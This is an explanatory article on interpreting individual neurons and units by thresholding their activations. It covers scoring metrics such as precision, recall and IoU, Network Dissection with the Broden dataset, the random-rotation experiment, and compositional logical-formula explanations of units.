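# Defining a neuron's concept by thresholding its highest activations

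## How a threshold turns a neuron into a yes/no detector

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each step produces intermediate numbers, and researchers who study how networks work often ask what a single one of these numbers responds to. They commonly record the number on many inputs, pick out the inputs on which it is highest, and name what those inputs have in common. If they are all pictures of dogs, the researchers call the number a dog detector. But the number varies continuously, so turning it into a yes/no detector requires a threshold.

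The simplest such number is the output of a neuron. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give a toy example in which a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products, which gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative sum with zero. This sum is positive, so the neuron's output is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same values, so its output is 0. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the counterpart of a neuron is a channel, which produces a map of numbers, one for each position.

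Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use *unit* for anything in a network that yields a single number for a given input, including neurons, channels and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal values as a combination of a few features out of many. A unit's value on an input x is its *activation*, f(x). The inputs on which researchers record activations make up the *probing dataset*. Depending on the study, one input may be a whole image, a single pixel, or a token, which is a word or a piece of one.

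A threshold t turns the unit into a yes/no detector whose output is yes when f(x) > t and no otherwise. The inputs that pass form the unit's *activating set*. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) build this set from the images that activate a unit most, keep the ones that resemble each other, and ask a vision-language model to name what they share. They acknowledge that the set may not fully characterize the unit.

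This approach treats a concept as a set of inputs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines a concept by its extension, the set of things it applies to, and interprets a unit by looking for a human-defined set that matches its activating set. Every activating set is therefore a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. When researchers call a unit *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several concepts people regard as unrelated, they are partly describing human vocabulary. This definition can't distinguish concepts that apply to the same inputs. For example, if every dog in a probing dataset stands on grass and no other image shows grass, no threshold will separate "dog" from "grass".

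Turning a label into a set also takes decisions. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret the label "years between 2000 and 2003" as a set of strings that includes "2001" and "the year before 2002". The label is ambiguous about whether 2000 and 2003 belong in the set, so the researchers had to decide, and they included both.

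### Four ways to set the threshold

The easiest threshold to choose is zero. Huang and colleagues use it for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, and Zhang and colleagues use it for sparse autoencoder features. Zero is a natural threshold after a ReLU because a unit at zero passes nothing on to the next layer. But with this threshold, a barely positive activation counts the same as the largest one recorded.

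The threshold can also be a fixed fraction of the neuron's maximum activation. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, studied 32 neurons in each of two networks, one that sorts music by genre and one by instrument. A three-second clip counts as a yes if it brings the neuron to at least 60% of its highest activation on the test data, and as a no at 20% or less. They leave out the clips in between and describe such cutoffs as heuristic. This method is vulnerable to outliers because the maximum comes from a single clip. If one clip drove a neuron to twice its next-highest activation, every other clip would fall below the 60% cutoff.

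A *quantile threshold* counts a fixed share of each unit's highest activations as yes. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses the top 0.5%. This makes units with very different ranges comparable, and a single outlier has little effect. But the size of the activating set doesn't depend on what the unit detects. In a collection of 10,000 images, the top 0.5% is always 50 images. If 200 images contain the concept, even a perfect unit finds only a quarter of them. If only 20 contain it, at least 30 of the 50 yes answers are wrong.

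The last method starts from labelled examples and looks for the value of t that best separates those with the concept from those without. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, pick the threshold with the highest *informedness*, which is the share of the concept's instances above t plus the share of all other inputs below it, minus 1. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, tries every distinct activation value of a neuron as a threshold. It summarizes the results in one score, the AUROC, instead of choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen token with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen token without it. Because these methods need labels, they can find only concepts that someone has already labelled.

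### Counting right and wrong answers

Once t is fixed, every input in a labelled probing dataset falls into one of four cells.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation above t (yes) | Hit | False alarm |
| Activation at or below t (no) | Miss | Correct rejection |

The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of the activating set that contains the concept.
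- Recall = hits / (hits + misses), the share of the concept's instances that the activating set captures.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.
- Accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) / all inputs.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses), the overlap of the activating set and the concept's set, divided by everything in either.

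These definitions treat the neuron as the detector and the concept labels as the truth. Huang and colleagues instead measure how well a label predicts the neuron's firing, so their precision is the recall in the list above, and vice versa. Oikarinen and colleagues follow them but describe both conventions. F1, IoU and accuracy are the same under either convention.

Suppose a neuron tends to respond to dogs, and a probing dataset has 10,000 images, 200 of which contain dogs. At a high threshold, the neuron fires on 100 images, 80 of which contain dogs. At a lower threshold, it fires on 400, 160 of which contain dogs. The last column describes a detector that always answers no.

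| | High threshold | Lower threshold | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 160 | 0 |
| False alarms | 20 | 240 | 0 |
| Misses | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct rejections | 9,780 | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.40 | undefined |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| IoU | 80/220 = 0.36 | 160/440 = 0.36 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% |

The first two columns show quite different detectors made from the same neuron. One is usually right when it fires but misses most dogs, while the other finds most dogs but is wrong more than half the time it fires. Both have the same IoU. They also have the same F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), as Oikarinen and colleagues show, so the two scores always rank detectors in the same order.

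Accuracy is misleading here because it ranks the lower threshold, which finds 160 of the 200 dogs, below a detector that finds none. The 9,800 images without dogs dominate the count, and nearly any detector that seldom fires gets them right. Researchers therefore prefer F1 or IoU for rare concepts, since neither counts correct rejections. However, *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that when a classifier's output carries no information, answering yes to everything maximizes F1. On the dog images, that gives a precision of 0.02, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.04, so a low F1 above zero is no evidence that a unit has anything to do with dogs.

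Which threshold best separates the examples therefore depends on the score used. Of the two thresholds in the table, the higher one has better accuracy, the lower one has much better informedness (0.78 against 0.40), and neither is better on F1 or IoU.

The choice of threshold also affects what a researcher concludes about the neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use precision and recall to diagnose why a label fits a neuron in a language model poorly. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something broader than the label. For example, they found a neuron in the Pythia family of language models that fires on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French text.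 This reasoning is sound for a given threshold, but they note that moving the threshold trades precision against recall. The dog neuron looks narrow at the high threshold and broad at the lower one, though the neuron is the same. The diagnosis is safer if it holds over a range of thresholds.

### What ten dog pictures establish

Many interpretations use only the *top-activating examples*, often 10 to 100 inputs. Suppose the dog neuron's ten highest activations all come from pictures of dogs. Looking only at those ten amounts to setting t just below the tenth-highest activation, which gives perfect precision.

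A researcher can't compute recall from the ten pictures alone, because it depends on how many dogs the rest of the dataset holds. If there are 200 dogs in total, recall is 0.05, and the other 190 might have activations just below the threshold or at zero. The ten pictures also don't determine precision at lower thresholds. If the threshold drops until 100 images pass, the 90 new ones might all be dogs or all be cats, so precision could be anything from 0.1 to 1.

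Gale and colleagues found a real unit of this sort in AlexNet, an image classifier. They recorded its activations on about 720,000 images, 1,241 of which showed Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images with the highest activations, 59 were Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. An earlier study had called a unit an object detector if its precision on the top 60 images exceeded 0.75, so this one qualifies. But the top 60 included only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch images, a recall of 0.05, and the unit's activation was exactly zero on 72 Monarch images.

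Lowering the threshold raises recall but sharply reduces precision. By Gale and colleagues' counts, a threshold of zero captures 94% of the Monarchs, but roughly 120,000 images exceed it, so precision is about 0.01. Even at the threshold with the best informedness, about 99 of every 100 images above it show something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other categories. Precision is low partly because Monarchs are rare in the collection. A unit that detected every Monarch and fired wrongly on just 1% of the other images would still have a precision below 0.15. Rarity does not explain the low recall at high thresholds.

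A neuron in the smallest Pythia model shows the same problem in text. Gurnee and colleagues found that it fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Yet in 16 of its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens, it fired on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would conclude that the neuron detects a fragment of German, and would miss nearly everything else it fires on.

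### The face neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford made an early and well-known claim that a single neuron detects a concept. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), they trained a nine-layer network on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, then checked whether any of its neurons could tell faces from other things.

Their test set held 37,000 images: 13,026 faces and the rest random objects. For each neuron, they found the lowest and highest activation on these images, tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between them, and kept the most accurate one. The best neuron reached 81.7% accuracy. Always answering no would have scored 64.8%. This is far below the 98% in the dog example because more than a third of the images were faces.

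Le and colleagues picked both the neuron and its threshold using the same images they scored it on, which tends to raise the score. They picked their baselines the same way. The best of 100,000 simple linear filters, each tested at 20 thresholds, reached 74%, and the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network reached 67%. The neuron's sensitivity to faces was real and came from training on images of faces. When they removed images with detectable faces from the training data and trained the network again, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%.

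The neuron's quality as a face detector is hard to judge from accuracy alone. An accuracy of 81.7% means about 6,770 errors. If all of them were missed faces, the neuron found only 48% of the faces but never fired on an image without one. If all were false alarms, it found every face, but a third of the images it fired on had none.

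## Network Dissection: scoring image units against labelled concepts

Le and colleagues searched a network's neurons for one face detector. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues scored every unit in a layer against more than a thousand concepts and gave each unit the best-fitting label. Le's face neuron only had to be active on images containing a face, but a unit in *Network Dissection* has to be active where the concept appears in the image, so each position on its activation map counts as a separate yes or no.

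Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection to compare networks. They define a layer's interpretability as how well its units match concepts that people have words for, and they measure it by counting the different concepts for which the layer has a detector.

### The Broden dataset

This scoring needs images in which someone has marked where each concept is. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, named Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). It holds 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues.

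| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Marked pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Marked pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Marked pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Every pixel, labelled automatically |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel marked "left front cat leg" in one of the source collections gets the labels "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as left and top, and dropped any label with fewer than 10 images.

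### From activations to a label

The procedure starts by running all the images through the network and recording each unit's map. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, for example, has 256 units, and each produces a map of 13 by 13 positions. Across all of Broden, that gives about 10.7 million activations per unit.

The threshold for unit k, written T_k, is the value that the unit's activation a_k exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images:

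P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

For an AlexNet unit, about 53,500 positions pass, an average of less than one per image. But a unit may exceed its threshold across half of one image and nowhere in the next hundred.

A 13-by-13 map is much coarser than the labels, so Network Dissection enlarges it to the size of the image using bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest recorded values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k form the unit's *mask* on that image, M_k(x). Because the averaging comes before the thresholding, the mask covers roughly rather than exactly 0.5% of all pixels. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) applies the threshold first and then enlarges the result.

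If L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c in image x, the unit's score for that concept is

IoU = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Both sums run over images, so this is one ratio for the whole dataset, not an average of the ratios for each image. Here is an example for a made-up unit on three images, with all figures in pixels.

| Image | Mask | Dog | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
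| A | 4,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 17,000 |

The IoU is 3,000/17,000, or 0.18. The false alarm in image B and the missed dog in image C both lower it. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept, so their version would exclude image B, and firing on images without dogs would not lower a unit's score.

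Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. When a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU, which gives every unit a single label but hides the other concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version of the work, mentions a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs. Later researchers allowed labels such as "horse OR dog" for such units.

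An IoU of 0.04 is a low bar, since it means that for every pixel in both the mask and the concept, 24 are in only one. Even the best units score far below 1. The project page of Bau and colleagues gives scores for units in three networks trained to classify places, and these are the highest for each concept.

| | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
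| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

### Why the size of a concept limits its score

Some of the reason for these low scores is arithmetic. Let m be the share of all pixels in the unit's mask and c the share that carry the concept's label. The overlap of the two can't be larger than the smaller set, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one. So

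IoU ≤ min(m, c) / max(m, c)

The threshold fixes m at about 0.005. A concept that covers 5% of pixels can therefore reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.10, even if the unit fires only on that concept. A concept that covers 20% can reach at most 0.025, which is too low for any unit to count as its detector.

The same reasoning gives the precision a unit needs. If a share p of the mask lies on the concept, the overlap is pm and the union is m + c − pm. Requiring pm / (m + c − pm) > 0.04 and solving for p gives

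p > (0.04 / 1.04) × (1 + c/m)

| Share of pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed to pass 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 11.5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Cannot pass |

The upper limit is 12.5% of pixels, where even perfect precision only equals the cut-off. A concept on less than 0.02% of pixels can't pass either, because it is so much smaller than the mask. An object that appears in 491 images, the average for Broden's objects, has to fill about 2.6% of each of them to clear that lower limit. Many objects in Broden are rare or small. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how well learned directions match concepts, kept only the object concepts that appear in at least 150 images and fill at least 1% of the image area, which left 148 of the 584.

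These figures are approximate, because the sums in the IoU skip some images. Not every source collection labels every category, so Bau and colleagues score a concept only on images that have at least one label of the same category. Texture labels, for example, come from a single collection that makes up about a tenth of Broden. If a unit fires only on those images, its mask covers close to 5% of the pixels counted for a texture concept, rather than 0.5%. The values of m, c and the ceiling then differ from those for the whole dataset.

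Bau and colleagues describe the IoU as an objective confidence score that is comparable across networks. That seems right when the concept is the same, as in the columns of the table of best units. It's less clear that scores for different concepts are comparable, though the top-label rule relies on comparing them. An IoU of 0.09 is nearly the highest possible for a concept that covers 5% of pixels but mediocre for one that covers 0.5%.

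Suppose a unit fires only on brown pixels, which cover 10% of the dataset, and its mask covers 0.5%. Its IoU for "brown" is 0.05. If 12% of the mask also lies on horses, which cover 0.5% of the dataset, its IoU for "horse" is 0.0006/0.0094, or 0.064. The unit is therefore labelled "horse", though 88% of its mask is on something else. In a similar real case, Zhou and colleagues show two units, one labelled for horses and the other for paintings, whose best label becomes "brown" at a looser threshold. They prefer the strict threshold because it brings out what distinguishes the two units. This is a fair reason if the goal is to tell units apart, but a weaker one for describing what makes a unit fire.

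The ceiling affects colours most. The eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so a colour covers 9% on average and its detector needs a precision of about 74%. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of pixels cannot pass, at least when the unit fires at its usual rate on the images counted in the score. Feucht and Bau describe a 2020 update to the method that uses the top 1% of activations, which doubles the ceiling for large concepts. With the same IoU cut-off, concepts covering up to 25% of pixels could then pass.

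### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues had online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk check the unit labels for an AlexNet trained to classify places. For each unit, the workers saw 15 images with its most active regions highlighted and said whether a given word or phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study. The workers didn't know which were which.

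| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an accepted human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The columns are AlexNet's five convolutional layers, from first to last. At conv5 the automatic labels do fairly well, though clearly worse than the human ones. The gap varies widely by type of concept. Zhou and colleagues report that at conv5 raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels on object units, compared with 90% of the human labels. On texture units they accepted 39%, compared with 96%. On scene units the automatic labels did slightly better, at 86% compared with 81%, though there were only 21 such units.

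The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method because the percentages cover only units whose human description had already passed one round of rating, which gave the human labels an advantage in the second. But excluding the other units, for which people had no good description to compare, makes the method look better as a way to label a whole layer. At conv5, 62 of the 256 units were excluded.

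More seriously, the raters saw only the patches where each unit was most active, so their verdicts miss the same evidence as the ten dog pictures. The dataset-wide IoU covers the whole mask and every labelled instance of the concept, so the two checks complement each other.

IoU and AUROC can rank concepts differently for the same unit. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) examines a unit in a ResNet18 network trained on places. The concepts with high IoU include "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", which look little like the unit's four most activating images. The concepts with the highest AUROC, which needs no threshold, include "throne room" and "fur", and resemble those images much more. One unit and four images are too little evidence to judge IoU, but this is the kind of mismatch one would expect if a concept's size affects its rank.

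### Concepts that Broden lacks

A simpler explanation for the weak results at conv1 is that, as Bau and colleagues write, Broden's colours and textures are enough to match good descriptions to only a minority of the units there. They also note that any unit matching a concept that people understand but Broden lacks will score poorly. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit responds to nothing people would recognize or that it responds to something Broden doesn't label.

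Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name and missing from the dataset. They add that a unit can be too specific for the vocabulary. A unit that detects the legs of wooden stools could do so very well, but it would cover so little of each chair that its IoU for "chair" would be low. In other cases the vocabulary has a word that fits, but not the one a person would choose. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method gave "crosswalk".

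Newer versions of the method try to loosen this constraint. The 2020 update that Feucht and Bau describe replaces the human pixel labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that marks which parts of an image show which concept. This lets researchers probe with images that nobody has labelled by hand. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) goes further by using segmentation models that aren't tied to a fixed list of concepts. Someone still has to decide which words to try, and the segmentation model's mistakes now affect the score.

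A vocabulary of 1,197 concepts is also large enough that some label will fit a unit fairly well by chance, particularly among concepts with only a dozen images. Bau and colleagues pick each unit's label using the same images they use to score it, much as Le and colleagues did with their face neuron. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this problem when they look for the best unit for a concept by choosing the unit on one part of Broden and reporting its score on another.

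### Counting detectors

Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten units that all detect dogs add one to the count.

In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate the first two layers, and most of the object and part detectors appear at conv5. The human descriptions show the same trend. Among the units that people could describe in Zhou and colleagues' breakdown, colours and textures account for 55 of 57 at conv1 and 35 of 194 at conv5, while objects increase from 2 to 114.

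In the last convolutional layer, ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which ranks second. Networks trained to classify places have more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted mostly by the object they show. Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene consists of many objects, so object detectors help to recognize it. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives exact counts for object detectors alone. The last column shows the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units in the layer.

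| Network | Trained on | Units | Object detectors | Unique object detectors | Unique per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 8.2 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 4.1 |

The ranking of networks depends on whether one counts all object detectors, unique ones, or unique ones per unit. ResNet has two to four times as many unique object detectors as AlexNet but eight times as many units, so AlexNet has more per unit. ResNet has more object detectors in total when trained on ImageNet than on Places, but fewer unique ones. The extra detectors are mostly duplicates. The ImageNet version has about 11 units for every object it detects, and "dog" is the most common label.

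Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the unique count may favour large networks. They also report the ratio of unique detectors to units, on which VGG ranks first, but they prefer the plain count as a measure of how many concepts a network covers. An experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that the count doesn't depend on size alone. They replaced AlexNet's final layers with a simpler output stage and widened conv5 from 256 units to 768. The number of unique detectors rose considerably while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts, so giving AlexNet as many units as ResNet doesn't produce a proportional gain in concepts.

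The script that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released for plotting such counts takes each unit's best label in each of the six categories and counts the unit in every category where that label's score passes 0.04. A unit can therefore count as both an object detector and a texture detector, even though the paper describes one label per unit. The count for one category may also include units whose best label overall belongs to another.

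A network's training task affects its detectors more than its random initial weights do. Three AlexNets trained from different initial weights had similar numbers of detectors. *Self-supervised* networks, which learn from a task that needs no human labels, have many texture detectors but few object detectors. One, trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, has almost no colour detectors. This is a useful check on the method, since a network that never receives colour as input cannot detect it.

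In the same colouring network, Zhou and colleagues' slides show units for trees and heads that just miss the cut-off, with IoUs of 0.039 and 0.038. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network, but that the networks' relative order stays stable. This is plausible, because the ceiling on IoU depends on the concept and restricts every network in much the same way. The argument doesn't extend to comparisons between kinds of concept. At a cut-off of 0.10, a concept covering more than 5% of pixels could no longer pass, so raising the cut-off would eliminate colours long before small objects.

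Stability under a different cut-off also doesn't imply stability under different images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ran Network Dissection with Broden on three networks in bootstrap experiments, which repeat an analysis on random resamples of the data. The results varied a lot between networks. They were most stable for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and most diverse for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

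The labels also let researchers follow a single unit as its network changes. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on places. Of the 256 units at conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. The researchers compared the old and new concepts of each changed unit and judged that 47 pairs shared a type of shape, 31 a texture and 18 a colour, while only 13 were similar types of object. Many of these units therefore kept a simpler visual property when their label changed.

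### Rotating the layer

All these counts rely on the assumption that a single unit is the right thing to label. Szegedy and colleagues had questioned this a few years earlier, when they found no difference in interpretability between individual units and random combinations of units. If that were correct, a label such as "lamp" would reflect something about the layer as a whole but nothing special about the unit that carries it.

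To see what is at stake, think of the 256 activations at one position of conv5 as a point in a space with 256 dimensions. Each unit is one axis of that space. Any other direction corresponds to a weighted sum of all the units, and a researcher can threshold such a sum just as easily as a real unit. Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses:

- Interpretable concepts lie in most directions. The axes look meaningful only because any direction would, and labelling individual units isn't an especially good way to understand the network.
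- Interpretable directions are unusual. Training lines them up with individual units, so the units are a meaningful way to divide up what the layer represents.

To distinguish between the two possibilities, Bau and colleagues drew a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the space without stretching it, and replaced the layer's output f(x) with r = Q f(x). Each new unit is a random mixture of the 256 old ones. If concepts lie in most directions, the new units should match different concepts, but about as many. If training has aligned concepts with the original units, the new units should match fewer.

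Rotating the original axes to random ones reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations produced smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both.

The rotation loses no information, because multiplying r by the transpose of Q recovers f(x) exactly. A network that does this before its next layer gives the same outputs as the original. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from the rotated version directly. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the top layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the ordinary representation and 51.7% with the rotated one. So two layers can be equally useful for classification but differ greatly in how many concepts their units match.

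Zhou and colleagues' examples offer a likely explanation for the earlier work's opposite conclusion. In one of them, the top-activating patches for a random combination of units look like a consistent set of heads, so the combination seems to be a head detector when judged by those patches alone. But its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit. The difference appears only when the score includes everything else above the threshold and all the heads below it.

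The experiment shows that single units match concepts better than random directions do, but not that they match better than every other direction. To test this, Fong and Vedaldi learned a weight for every unit in a layer for each concept, then took the weighted sum of the units' thresholded maps. On images held out from training, the weighted combinations outperformed the best single unit on average in every category, and by up to four times for some colours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, segmentation performance peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A unit that Network Dissection labels a dog detector may well be the best single unit for dogs but carry only part of the layer's information about them.

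Researchers have since applied the same scoring rule to learned directions instead of individual units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 directions in a ResNet18 and scored them with Network Dissection, keeping the 0.04 cut-off. It counted 407 interpretable detectors for 269 different concepts: 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures, 11 parts, 4 materials and 1 colour.

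## Compositional Explanations: labels built with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, so a unit that responds to both horses and dogs is labeled as a detector for only one of them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the thresholded mask but replaces the single label with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

### Searching for a formula

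"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify places. The images came from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden, and were labeled with 1,105 concepts. The threshold again kept the top 0.5% of activations.

A formula also defines a set of pixels. "A OR B" covers every pixel with either label, "A AND B" covers those with both, and "A AND NOT B" covers those with A but not B. The formula's score is the IoU between its pixels and the unit's mask over the whole dataset.

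There are too many formulas to score them all. With these three connectives, 1,105 concepts give about 3.7 million formulas of two concepts and 12 billion of three, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Combine each of the ten with every concept, using each connective. This gives about 33,000 new formulas to score.
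3. Keep the ten best and repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length, measured in concepts.

Unit 106 shows how a description can change as the formula grows.

| Maximum length | Formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bullring | 0.05 |
| 3 | bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court | 0.12 |
| 10 | The same, plus five more places joined with OR (three for baseball, one each for tennis and badminton), minus football fields and railings | 0.17 |

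Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields. It seems right that the unit detects sports fields in general, since eight kinds of field and court are unlikely to end up together by accident. The football exception is less certain because of how IoU treats exclusions.

If a formula has an IoU of J, adding a concept with OR raises the score when the ratio of pixels inside the mask to pixels outside it, among those added, is greater than J. Removing a concept with AND NOT raises the score when that ratio, among the pixels removed, is less than J. When unit 106's formula has an IoU of about 0.16, excluding football fields raises the score even if the unit fires on 13% of the pixels removed, which would be about 26 times its average rate. The unit may well respond to football fields, but less reliably than to the other sports fields.

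### What the formulas look like

Across all 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Mu and Andreas then took a random sample of 128 units and compared each unit's images with its ten-concept formula by hand.

| Verdict | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The images share a pattern and the words are related | 50 | Towers, bathrooms |
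| The images share a pattern but the words are unrelated | 28 | cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
| The unit detects a narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

The first three groups make up the 69% of units that had learned a meaningful combination, and the remaining 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

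The formulas also made the units look more distinct. With one concept each, 15 units were labelled "pool table" and 12 "house", and only 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit. With three concepts, 97% did. Mu and Andreas read this as evidence of specialization, but the evidence is weak. With billions of formulas available, two similar units can easily get slightly different ones. For example, three units got "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others got "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as different labels, though all five units may detect bathroom fixtures.

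Editing images to match the formulas gives better evidence that the formulas are useful. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas turned the water in one such image blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". The same edit also fooled other networks, so it probably exploits a bias in the training images and not just a quirk of this unit. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made the ResNet-18 predict "clean room", but didn't fool the other networks. These few hand-built examples show that a formula can predict behaviour, but not how often it does.

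### Neurons in a language model

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They recorded the 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer on 10,000 sentence pairs. The concepts were mostly simple facts about wording, such as whether "sleeping" appears in the hypothesis. An extra operator, NEIGHBORS, replaced a word with the five words closest to it in meaning. They set the threshold at zero and left out neurons active on fewer than 5% of the pairs.

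Many formulas revealed shortcuts in the model's reasoning. Neuron 39 fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and it pushes the model towards answering "contradiction". Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction", though the premise doesn't rule that out.

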